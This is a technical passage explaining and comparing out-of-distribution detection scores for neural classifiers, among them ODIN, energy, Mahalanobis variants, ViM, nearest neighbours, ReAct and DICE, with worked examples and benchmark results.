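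The gradient ∇_x gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the top probability. ODIN changes every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction, runs the classifier again and uses the new top probability as the score. Liang and colleagues found that the gradient tends to be larger for in-distribution images, so the change raises their scores more.

To see what the temperature does, suppose a picture of a dog has logits of 6 for dog, 5 for cat and −4 for horse. Dogs look a little like cats and nothing like horses, at least to this classifier. An OOD picture has logits of 6, 4.31 and 4.31. MSP is 0.73 for both. With T = 10, the top probability is 0.44 for the dog and 0.37 for the OOD picture. At T = 1 only the closest rivals have much effect on the softmax, while at a high temperature every class counts. For large T and K classes,

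max_k p_k(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (1/T) Σ_j (z_max − z_j))

so ranking inputs by this probability is nearly the same as ranking them by the average gap between the largest logit and the others.

With a DenseNet, another image network, trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε for each OOD dataset using 1,000 pictures from that same dataset, which is the most favorable kind of OOD validation data. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticizes this procedure and searches for ε using only ID data. Even with tuning, ODIN did little for near OOD inputs. With a DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, FPR95 on the other 20 fell only from 84% to 81%. ODIN is also slower than the other scores here because it computes a gradient and runs the classifier twice.

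*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses the average gap itself as a score, called LogitGap:

S_gap(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠max} (z_max − z_j)

This is the quantity Liang and colleagues had derived as the high-temperature limit of their softmax score. The 2025 paper adds a version that keeps only the N largest logits, because the logits of very unlikely classes overlap heavily between ID and OOD inputs. N can be a fixed share of the classes, such as 20%, or it can come from a search that needs at most 100 ID examples. Instead of real outliers, the search uses artificial OOD features, made by mixing the features of those examples and adding noise.

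The paper motivates LogitGap with two sets of logits, (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), that differ in size but have the same MSP of 0.70. LogitGap doesn't separate them either, since the average gap is 1.54 in both cases. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither score. LogitGap does better on cases like the dog, where the average gap is 5.5, compared with 1.69 for the OOD picture.

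The paper offers two theorems in support, one of which concerns why the gap should be smaller for OOD inputs. It assumes two classes whose features each follow a Gaussian distribution, and OOD features that are a mixture of the two classes' features plus noise. An average OOD input then lies between the two class means, so the class an ID input doesn't belong to has a lower logit, on average, than the same class has for an OOD input. The assumption might fit an animal that looks half like a cat and half like a dog, but it doesn't fit an input whose features lie away from the line between the classes.

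The other theorem states that, for logits between −1 and 1, LogitGap has an FPR no higher than the softmax score's if the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). With 1,000 classes, that means a temperature above 1,998. At such temperatures the softmax score already ranks inputs almost exactly as the full LogitGap does, so the theorem would add little even if it held. The published proof also does not establish the theorem, because it requires the temperature to be at least 2(K − 1) times a factor that is greater than 1 and depends on the temperature.

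For the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest logit averaged 9.0 on CIFAR-10 pictures, 7.7 on CIFAR-100 pictures and 5.5 on house numbers. The other logits averaged −0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The gap between the largest logit and the others is therefore smaller on CIFAR-100 and house numbers, mostly because the largest logit is lower, but also because the others are higher.

### Entropy and GEN

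Entropy also takes account of all the classes. It is highest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one class has all the probability, so the score is negative entropy. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) compared this score with MSP across many networks and found that negative entropy improved detection in most cases.

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed a generalized entropy that reacts more strongly to small probabilities:

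S_GEN(x) = −Σ_{m=1}^{M} p_(m)^γ (1 − p_(m))^γ

Here p_(1) to p_(M) are the M largest probabilities and γ is a number between 0 and 1. DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, the documentation for a software implementation of the score, recommends γ = 0.1 and explains that dropping the smallest probabilities makes the score less sensitive to minor variations. With γ = 0.1, even very unlikely classes can add substantially to the sum. A probability of 0.0001 contributes about 0.40, compared with 0.79 for a probability of 0.1.

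The table compares the scores on the examples above, using all three classes for GEN and LogitGap.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Negative energy | LogitGap | GEN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (9, 2, 1) | 0.999 | 9 | 9.00 | 7.5 | −1.46 |
| (5, −2, −3) | 0.999 | 5 | 5.00 | 7.5 | −1.46 |
| (6, 5, −4) | 0.73 | 6 | 6.31 | 5.5 | −2.06 |
| (6, 4.31, 4.31) | 0.73 | 6 | 6.31 | 1.69 | −2.46 |

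Only the maximum logit and energy separate the top pair, and only LogitGap and GEN separate the bottom pair. GEN is computed from the softmax probabilities, which don't preserve the overall level of the logits, so no choice of γ or M can recover it.

### Does energy measure how probable an input is?

Liu and colleagues argue that energy has a theoretical advantage as well, because it is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. If so, a low score would mean that an input is improbable under the training distribution. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sets out the usual derivation. It treats each logit as an unnormalized log-probability of the input and the class together:

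p(x, k) = exp(z_k(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total over all inputs and classes equal to 1. Summing over the classes gives the probability density of the input alone:

log p(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k(x)) − log Z = −E(x) − log Z

Since Z is the same for every input, ranking inputs by negative energy would be the same as ranking them by density.

The algebra is correct, but it starts from an assumption that ordinary training does not enforce. A classifier learns only the probability of each class given the input, and adding the same amount to all of an input's logits leaves those probabilities unchanged. Burapacheep and Li (2024) use this fact in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* to prove that energy need not reflect the density.

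Subtracting the log-sum-exp of each input's logits from those logits leaves any trained classifier's probabilities, accuracy and training loss unchanged. But it makes the energy exactly zero for every input, so energy then detects out-of-distribution inputs no better than chance.

Real networks don't behave like this, and training does tend to give ID inputs low energy. When the correct class already has the largest logit, a small change to the logits in the direction that lowers the loss also raises their log-sum-exp, and so lowers the energy. But the ordinary loss has no term that lowers the log-sum-exp for inputs outside the training set. Energy works when unfamiliar inputs produce smaller logits, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, but the density argument doesn't guarantee that they will.

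Burapacheep and Li propose a score, INK, for which the likelihood reading does hold under stated conditions. Their network rescales each input's features to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and gives each class c a direction μ_c. They assume that the features h of each class follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere:

p(h | c) = A · exp(μ_c · h / τ)

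The constants A and τ are the same for all classes. If the classes are equally common, the density of the features is the average of these terms, and

τ log Σ_c exp(μ_c · h / τ) = τ log p(h) + constant

The left side is the negative energy of this classifier at temperature τ. If the classes are not equally common, the formula must weight each term by its class's known share.

This result doesn't carry over to an arbitrary classifier that is already trained. Burapacheep and Li used a loss based on this model to train CIFAR networks for 500 epochs and to fine-tune an existing ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K for 100 epochs. The likelihood is also computed for the features, not the picture, so two very different pictures with the same features get the same likelihood. Their loss fits only the probability of the class given the features. Multiplying every class's density by the same function of h would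 leave that probability unchanged, so a low loss can't confirm that the features follow the assumed distribution.

INK had an average FPR95 of 15% on three far OOD datasets, compared with 38% for the energy score on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The two networks differed in training as well as in score, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the likelihood model.

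*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) reaches a similar result for features that follow one Gaussian distribution per class. For such features, a log-sum-exp score follows the density while MSP does not, but the score uses distances from the class means instead of the classifier's logits. Someone with an ordinary classifier can still use energy, but has no grounds for interpreting it as the probability of an input.

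### Which score works best?

The table below gives each score's FPR95 and AUROC, in that order, as percentages. Liu and colleagues tested the WideResNet, and Burapacheep and Li tested the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports the results for the other two models. One of these is CLIP, which compares an image with the names of the ImageNet-1K classes. NINCO is a hand-checked set of images from 64 classes that are not in ImageNet-1K.

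| Model, ID data and OOD data | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ODIN | GEN | LogitGap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, six datasets | 51.0 / 90.9 | – | 33.0 / 91.9 | 35.7 / 91.1 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, six datasets | 37.2 / 89.8 | 48.2 / 89.9 | 48.3 / 90.0 | 63.8 / 86.3 | 41.0 / 90.3 | 34.9 / 90.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K, three far datasets | 51.5 / 85.3 | – | 38.4 / 89.9 | 44.0 / 88.8 | – | – |
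| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K, NINCO (near) | 56.9 / 80.0 | – | 60.6 / 79.7 | 68.1 / 77.8 | – | – |
| CLIP, ImageNet-1K, NINCO and two others | 78.8 / 77.2 | 77.5 / 77.0 | 81.6 / 74.8 | – | – | 75.2 / 79.2 |

In the two CIFAR-10 tests, energy had a much lower FPR95 than MSP on the WideResNet but a much higher one on the ResNet-50. This reversal appears on each of the three OOD datasets that both tests include, so differences in the other datasets don't explain it. On house numbers, for example, energy had an FPR95 of 35% to 36% on both networks, while MSP had 48% on the WideResNet and 26% on the ResNet-50. The reversal must come from the networks or from how the researchers trained them, and training recipes can change the ranking of scores.

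On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the AUROCs of all the scores except ODIN are within one point of each other, but their FPR95 values range from 35% to 48%. FPR95 depends heavily on the ID inputs with the lowest scores. If a few percent of the ID images have unusually small logits, the energy threshold has to drop far enough to accept them, which also lets in many OOD inputs. If a paper reports only one of the two measures, switching from one score to another can therefore appear to have a large or negligible effect, depending on which measure it reports.

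ODIN's poor result on this network is surprising, because at a high temperature its softmax score should rank inputs in almost the same order as the full LogitGap. The difference must come from ODIN's change to the input, the temperature used or the number of logits LogitGap keeps. LogitGap has the best figures in both tests that include it, but both tests come from the paper that introduced it.

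On the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, energy is clearly better than MSP for far-OOD inputs. For near-OOD inputs, MSP matches energy on AUROC and has a lower FPR95. This is probably because the largest logit stays high for a new class that resembles a known one, so the competition between classes becomes the more useful signal. But on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, Burapacheep and Li found that energy had a higher near-OOD AUROC than MSP (79.4% versus 77.6%) and almost the same FPR95. MSP is a reasonable choice when the classes are few and distinct or when the expected OOD inputs are similar to them, but it still accepts 57% of the new objects in NINCO as familiar.

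## Scoring an input from the features before the last layer

An OOD input can have exactly the logits of a cat if it is unusual only in a direction that the head ignores, like input C in the cat-and-dog sketch. Suppose the three-animal classifier has three features, and the head's weights are (1, 0, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.87, 0) for dog and (−0.5, −0.87, 0) for horse. Suppose also that the third feature stays near zero throughout the training data. A picture with features (3, 0, 4) is then unlike the training pictures, but it has the same logits as a picture with features (3, 0, 0), which are 3, −1.5 and −1.5, because the third feature has zero weight for every class.

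Real heads lose information in the same way. ResNet-50's head turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits for ImageNet-1K, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. Scores computed from the features can use those directions, but nearly all such scores are calibration-time methods, so they need the training data.

### ViM: turning the residual into a logit

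Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, measure how far an input's features lie from the region that training features occupy, and treat the result as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class. They first shift the features so that the head's constants b_k drop out. They then pass training pictures through the network and find the directions that carry most of the length of the shifted features. Together these directions form the principal subspace. The residual r(x) is the length of the part of an input's feature vector that lies outside it, and the virtual logit is

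z_0 = α · r(x), with α = (average largest logit) / (average residual)

where both averages are over training pictures. The factor α puts the residual on the same scale as the ordinary logits. Without it, a small residual would have almost no effect on the softmax.

In the example, take the plane of the first two features as the principal subspace, and suppose that training pictures have an average largest logit of 3 and an average residual of 1, so that α is 3. The picture with features (3, 0, 0) has a virtual logit of 0, and the softmax gives the virtual class 5% of the probability. For (3, 0, 4) the virtual logit is 12 and the virtual class gets 99.99%. Ranking inputs by this probability, from low to high, is the same as ranking them from high to low by

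S_ViM(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − α · r(x)

which is the negative energy minus the scaled residual.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K. On pictures of textures, the residual alone had an AUROC of 98% and energy alone had 81%. On pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist, energy did better than the residual, with 84% compared with 77%. ViM beat both, with 99% on textures and 89% on iNaturalist. It improved on energy by less on iNaturalist because those pictures had an average residual of 4.7, compared with 8.2 for textures.

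ViM averaged 90.9% AUROC over four OOD sets, 4.3 points above the next best score. One of the sets, ImageNet-O, contains images selected because they fool detectors, which probably hurts logit-based scores most. Without that set, ViM's lead drops to 2.9 points.

The method can work even when the head doesn't have more inputs than outputs. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so its head may discard nothing, but its training features still concentrate in some directions more than others. On this model, ViM scored slightly higher than energy, 96.2% to 94.9%.

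### Mahalanobis distance

ViM's residual takes no account of classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead measure the distance to the nearest class. They compute the mean μ_c of each class's training features, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class means. The score is

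S_Maha(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives a deviation more weight in directions where the features usually vary less. If the features have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 16 in the second.

Apart from a constant, this score is the log-density of the features under the nearest class's Gaussian distribution, if every class has the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by showing that such Gaussians give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. As with INK, though, the right class probabilities don't prove that the features follow the assumed distribution.

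For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the detector stores about 2 million numbers for the class means and 4.2 million for Σ⁻¹. Applying the formula separately to every class takes on the order of C · D² multiplications for C classes and D features. Multiplying the features and the means by a square root of Σ⁻¹ first turns the score into an ordinary squared distance and reduces the number of multiplications to about D² + C · D.

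For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, the plain score had an FPR95 of 45%, compared with 68% for MSP and 13% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues beat ODIN only after adding a small ODIN-style change to the input, which lowered FPR95 to 8%. They then also combined scores from all layers, which lowered it to 4%, and fitted the weight of each layer on validation samples. Later comparisons usually leave out both additions.

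The class means may not matter much. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) replaced them with a single mean and covariance for all the training data, and this score did as well as the original. If they don't matter much, the distance works mainly by finding features that are unusual for the whole training set, much as ViM's residual does.

### Subtracting what all classes share

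The plain score is weaker on near-OOD inputs. To find out why, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, split the distance into contributions from separate directions, using a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD inputs were clearly further away than ID inputs. In the remaining directions the two were about equally far, but there are so many of these directions that their sum obscured the difference.

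The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, MD_0, which uses one mean and one covariance for the whole training set:

S_rel(x) = −min_c [MD_c(x) − MD_0(x)]

MD_c is the squared distance to class c, as defined in the formula above. Suppose two classes have means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), with a variance of 1 around each mean in both directions. Over the whole training set, the variance is 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

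| Input | Distance to nearest class | Distance to whole training set | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID, features (3, 3) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| OOD, features (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| OOD, features (3, 10) | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |

The relative distance separates the first two inputs, which the plain distance can't do. But the subtraction also removes any deviation in a direction that the classes share, so an input that is extremely unusual in such a direction looks normal, as the last row shows. ViM's residual is designed to catch this kind of deviation.

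In Ren and colleagues' experiments, switching from the plain distance to the relative one raised AUROC from 75% to 81% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 53% to 69% on DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria. MSP already reached 80% and 67% on these tasks, so much of the gain only brought the distance score up to MSP's level. The gain also depended on the model, since the plain distance did slightly better than the relative one (94.4% to 93.1%) on a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

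### Why feature length misleads the distance

Both versions assume that a class's features follow a Gaussian. In a space of about a thousand dimensions, all the feature vectors of one class should then have nearly the same length. *Mahalanobis++* checked this on SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, and found that lengths varied far more than they would under a Gaussian, both within and between classes.

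This seems to distort the distance because long feature vectors also lie further from their class mean, so they dominate the shared covariance. A short vector can't deviate much on that scale, whatever its direction, which would explain why the score often accepts short vectors as ID. Plain-colored pictures are an extreme case, since they activate few units. The Mahalanobis score on SwinV2-B wrongly accepted more than 10% of the pictures in ten of 17 such artificial image types.

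The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

With this change, the number of failed image types fell from ten to zero. On NINCO, FPR95 fell from 58% to 31%.

*Mahalanobis++* repeated the comparison on 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets. Normalizing the features lowered the plain distance's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 41.9% for ViM and 53.0% for energy. On 30 of the models, the normalized plain distance was the best score tested. Normalizing helped the relative distance less, lowering its average from 41.8% to 38.9%. It made the plain distance worse on three models: one ResNet-50, from 49.5% to 52.0%, and two vision transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularization. The transformers' feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian predicts, so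 normalizing had little to correct.

Normalization also discards feature length, so when OOD features are shorter than in-distribution ones, the energy score benefits from the difference but the normalized distance can't. *Mahalanobis++* argues that this difference doesn't hold in general, since earlier evidence for it came mostly from simple networks trained for a long time.

### Nearest neighbors

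Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the Gaussian assumption altogether. A statistical test on their networks had rejected it for the features of each class. They store the normalized features of the training examples and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest one:

S_kNN(x) = −‖ĥ − ĥ_(k)‖

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, so comparing distances amounts to comparing angles. Using the k-th nearest neighbor instead of the nearest makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet-1K.

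Storing the features of all 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures takes about 10 gigabytes for a ResNet-50. A random 1% of them works just as well with k reduced to 10, giving an FPR95 of 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set. Processing one picture, including running the network, took 10.3 milliseconds with the full set and 7.0 with the sample. MSP also took 7.0 milliseconds, and the paper's Mahalanobis detector took 35.8.

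On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbor score had an average FPR95 of 29%, against 38% for both Mahalanobis and energy. On ImageNet-1K, it averaged 54.7% against energy's 58.4%, but the whole advantage came from textures, where it had 11% and energy had 54%. Energy was better on the other three sets by 4 to 13 points. Sun and colleagues reached a much lower average, 38%, with a network trained by a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together. This isn't an option when the classifier must stay fixed. Their often-cited finding that normalization improves FPR95 by 61 points also comes from the contrastive network.

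They prove that if OOD features are spread evenly over the region where ID features are rare, thresholding this distance matches the best possible decision rule with densities estimated from the neighbors. Near-OOD inputs break that condition because their features gather close to those of a similar known class.

### Scores based on the arrangement of the classes

If a classifier's features gather around its head weights, as in neural collapse, the head itself describes where the classes lie, and a detector has much less to store. NCI, which Liu and Qin derived from this idea, adds two terms:

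S_NCI(x) = w_c · (h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖ + β ‖h‖₁

Here c is the predicted class, μ is the average training feature and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The first term is the cosine Liu and Qin used to study neural collapse, multiplied by the length of the class weights. The second term raises the score for longer features. They added it because clusters are looser in networks such as an ImageNet ResNet-50. They choose β using images of random noise in place of real outliers. In their CIFAR-10 test after 50 passes through the training data, the full score had an AUROC of 94% on house numbers, compared with 91% for MSP.

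NECO, from Ben Ammar and colleagues, asks what share of an input's feature vector lies within the main directions of the training features:

S_NECO(x) = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖

where P projects the features onto those directions. It uses the same split as ViM's residual, but as a proportion, and leaves out the logits.

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, start from the classifier's decisions. They ask how far the features would have to move before the prediction changed to another class k, and estimate this as the gap between the two logits divided by the distance between the two sets of weights. The estimate is never too large, and it is exact for the nearest boundary. ID features tend to lie further from the boundaries than OOD features do. But any feature vector far from the training average also tends to be far from the boundaries, so their score,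 fDBD, divides by that distance as well:

S_fDBD(x) = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{k≠c} (z_c − z_k) / (‖w_c − w_k‖ · ‖h − μ‖)

If all the class weights are equally far apart, fDBD is LogitGap divided by the distance from the training average, up to a constant. That division lets fDBD detect the picture with features (3, 0, 4), which LogitGap can't.

The next table shows these scores for the three-animal example, with the training average at the origin and β = 0.1. The last row is an input that points in the cat direction but activates the features only weakly.

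| Features | Maximum logit | ViM | NECO | fDBD | NCI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0, 0), a cat | 3 | 3.02 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| (3, 0, 4) | 3 | −8.98 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.1 |

NECO and fDBD detect the unusual direction but miss the weak activation, while the maximum logit detects only the weak activation. NCI should detect both, but with this β the extra length of (3, 0, 4) exactly cancels its worse angle. With β = 0.01, the first two scores would be 1.03 and 0.67. Noise images may be poor for choosing β, because real OOD inputs can have long features in unfamiliar directions.

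In Liu and Qin's comparison of scores on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with ordinary training, fDBD had the lowest average FPR95 at 31%, just ahead of ViM at 32% and nearest neighbors at 34%. This lead doesn't hold on larger tasks. Across the 44 ImageNet models in *Mahalanobis++*, fDBD averaged 47.8% and NECO 46.0%, both better than energy but worse than ViM.

### Novelty as added diversity

The score in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) is close to these, although it is defined in terms of diversity. It measures how much a new input would increase the diversity of a class's stored features. Diversity here is roughly the number of distinct items in a set, so two identical features count as 1 and two perpendicular ones as 2. An input that adds a lot of diversity is probably OOD.

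To make this fast, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the main direction u_c of each class's normalized features. The novelty for class c then depends on the input's features only through (u_c · ĥ)², their squared cosine with u_c. The detector sums these novelties, weighted by the softmax probabilities, and can subtract a term for the whole training set, as the relative Mahalanobis distance does. They report that 1% of the training data is enough.

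The scores have quite different requirements. In the table, C is the number of classes, D is the number of features, d is the number of main directions, and n is the number of stored examples.

| Score | Stored from training | Extra multiplications per input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViM, NECO | d directions; also α for ViM | about d · D |
| Mahalanobis, with or without normalization | C means and a D × D matrix | D² + C · D, or C · D² if done class by class |
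| Relative Mahalanobis | one more mean and matrix | a further D² |
| Nearest neighbors | n feature vectors | up to n · D |
| NCI | one mean | about D |
| fDBD | one mean | about C + D |
| Vendi novelty score | one direction per class | about C · D |

On a small network, the added time is noticeable but not large. Liu and Qin measured 0.53 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image with MSP or fDBD, 0.70 with ViM, 1.95 with nearest neighbors and 2.83 with Mahalanobis.

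### Earlier layers

All the scores so far can miss a difference that the network filters out before its last features. Earlier layers respond to edges, colors and textures, which matter less for the final decision, so differences in them may still be visible there. GRAM, proposed by Sastry and Oore in 2020, records which patterns occur together at each layer. It multiplies the activations of every pair of channels and adds up the products over the image. For each class, it stores the smallest and largest values found in training. An input's score drops by the amount its values fall outside the ranges for its predicted class, summed over the layers.

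Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the energy formula to the activations of every layer in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The best layer for each OOD set had an average AUROC of 90% on near OOD data and 96% on far, compared with 88% and 91% for the logits. But they needed the OOD labels to identify that layer and to choose the sign of the score, because some layers had lower energy for OOD inputs than for ID ones. When they combined all the layers without using labels, the best of three methods reached 85% and 89%, worse than the logits alone.

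The best layer depended on the kind of shift. Early layers were good at detecting corrupted versions of familiar pictures, while later layers were usually better for new classes. In the same study, a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 99% on handwritten digits, compared with 94% for energy, but only 60% on near-OOD data, compared with 88% for energy. Wang and colleagues also found that adding lower layers to the Mahalanobis score on BiT cut its average AUROC from 87% to 56%. Using earlier layers therefore helps when unfamiliar inputs also differ in low-level appearance, but can make detection much worse when they differ only in content.

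*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) combines layers by comparing an input with class prototypes at each one. At each layer, the method averages each channel's activations over the image and normalizes the resulting vector. A class's prototype is the mean of these vectors over some labelled ID examples, normalized again. A new input's score at one layer is its cosine similarity to the closest prototype, and its final score is the average over layers. The main experiments weighted all layers equally, so the weights needed no tuning on OOD data.

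On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with five OOD sets of scenes, textures, plants and animals, the method averaged 95.0% AUROC, compared with 91.7% for NNGuide, a score that uses neighbors in the last features. With CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the OOD sets, its lead over NNGuide shrank to 0.7 points. The method also had the best average on an ImageNet ResNet-50, 3.4 points ahead of Mahalanobis. On a RegNet, it came second, 3.5 points behind ReAct, which clips large activations. Gul and colleagues did not compare it with *Mahalanobis++*, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from using more layers and how much from normalizing them.

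### Features from large pretrained models

Better features may matter more than a better score. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 59 combinations of a frozen pretrained model and a task, 51 in vision and 8 in language. They compared two very different detectors that don't use class labels.

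Their global detector is a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance. The local one, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the ID features, which takes about two minutes. This model estimates s(h), the gradient of the log-density at a point, and from it the ratio

T(h) = ‖s(h)‖² / κ(h)

where κ(h) measures how sharply the log-density curves there. For a standard Gaussian in many dimensions, T is close to 1 for nearly all samples. It is 0 at the exact center, where the density is highest but samples almost never fall. ReSCOPED flags an input if its T is unusual compared with the values for ID data.

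The table gives AUROC for the global detector, then the local one. DINOv3 is a family of image models trained without labels, and Qwen3 is a family of language models. The image task is to detect new classes from SSB-hard and NINCO, with 200 ImageNet classes as ID data. CLINC150 contains requests to a virtual assistant, with some kinds of request held out as OOD. The SST task uses film reviews as ID data and other kinds of text as OOD data.

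| Model | ImageNet-200 | CLINC150 | SST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 small | 0.707 / 0.614 | – | – |
| DINOv3 base | 0.797 / 0.834 | – | – |
| DINOv3 large | 0.887 / 0.882 | – | – |
| BERT | – | 0.791 / 0.815 | 0.965 / 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | – | 0.856 / 0.856 | 0.939 / 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | – | 0.867 / 0.861 | 0.934 / 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | – | 0.903 / 0.900 | 0.951 / 0.949 |

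The better detector varies from task to task with the weaker models, but the gap between the two almost disappears with the largest ones. On ImageNet-200, it falls from 0.093 to 0.037 and then to 0.005. Both detectors still score below 0.9 there, so the gap can't be shrinking just because they are approaching a perfect score.

On SST, the gap between the local and global detectors closed only because the local one caught up. The global detector did best with BERT, the oldest and weakest of the language models, so larger models don't improve every detector on every task. Barkley and colleagues also chose ReSCOPED's noise level by testing how well it separated house numbers from pictures of faces, a minor use of OOD validation data that the global detector doesn't need. Results from only two detectors are also weak evidence that the choice of detector stops mattering.

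Using DINOv3 large, ReSCOPED distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 94.3%, without labels or fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues had reached 94.4% with class-based Mahalanobis distances, but they used a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

A pretrained model, however, has been trained on far more than the classifier's own training set. An enormous collection of web images will usually include classes that are missing from CIFAR-100. Even though those images aren't labelled as outliers, training on them can produce features that separate the known classes from many others. The results in *Mahalanobis++* suggest how much this helps. With the normalized distance, the base-size ConvNeXtV2 had an average FPR95 of 37.5% when it was trained only on ImageNet-1K, and 21.0% when it was first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. A classifier that started from such a model already has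 these features. If the classifier was trained only on its own classes, a pretrained model could be run alongside it, but the detector would then use the second network's features, not the classifier's.

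## Editing activations before scoring

All the scores so far use the network's features unchanged. Another family of methods changes the features, or the head weights applied to them, and then usually computes the energy score from the new logits. The stored weights stay the same, so the original classifier remains available.

Editing activations can help when a single large feature raises an OOD input's logit. For example, if a class's head weights all equal 1, an ID input with features (1, 1, 1, 1) has a logit of 4, and an OOD input with features (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 6) has a logit of 7.5. The OOD input looks more familiar, even though three of its four features are weaker. Limiting every feature to at most 1.2 leaves the ID logit at 4 and lowers the OOD logit to 2.7, so the ID input now looks more familiar.

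### ReAct: clipping the largest activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, turned this idea into a detector:

1. Pass ID data through the network and find the value c that 90% of the activations in the features stay below.
2. For a new input, replace each feature h_i with min(h_i, c).
3. Compute the logits from the clipped features, then the energy score.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the average activation on in-distribution (ID) pictures was nearly the same for every unit. On pictures from iNaturalist, the average varied widely between units and was very high for some. An unfamiliar picture can therefore produce a large logit through a few very high activations, even if most units are only weakly active. Clipping high activations removes more of the total activation for such a picture than for an ID one.

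The spikes may come partly from batch normalization, a step in many convolutional networks that shifts and rescales activations using averages and variances from the training data. These statistics don't fit OOD pictures. When Sun and colleagues used statistics from a batch of OOD pictures instead, the spikes disappeared, and the AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 90% to 99.6%, compared with 96% for ReAct. This result supports the explanation, but the method isn't a usable detector because it requires knowing in advance which pictures are OOD. Batch normalization can't be the only cause, because networks with two other kinds of normalization showed a similar pattern. ReAct lowered the average FPR95 from 66% to 52% with one kind and from 50% to 27% with the other.

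Real classifier heads have negative weights as well as positive ones, and clipping a large activation raises the logit if its weight is negative. The proof in *ReAct* that clipping lowers OOD logits more than ID logits therefore assumes that each class's weights have a positive sum. Adding the same constant to every weight can ensure this without changing the softmax probabilities, but it changes the energy, so the assumption still matters for energy scores.

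### DICE: keeping the weights that contribute most

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, edit the head instead of the features:

1. For every head weight, multiply it by the feature it applies to and average the product over ID data. This is the weight's contribution.
2. Keep the weights with the largest contributions, for example the top 30%, and treat the others as zero.
3. Compute the logits with the remaining weights, then the energy score.

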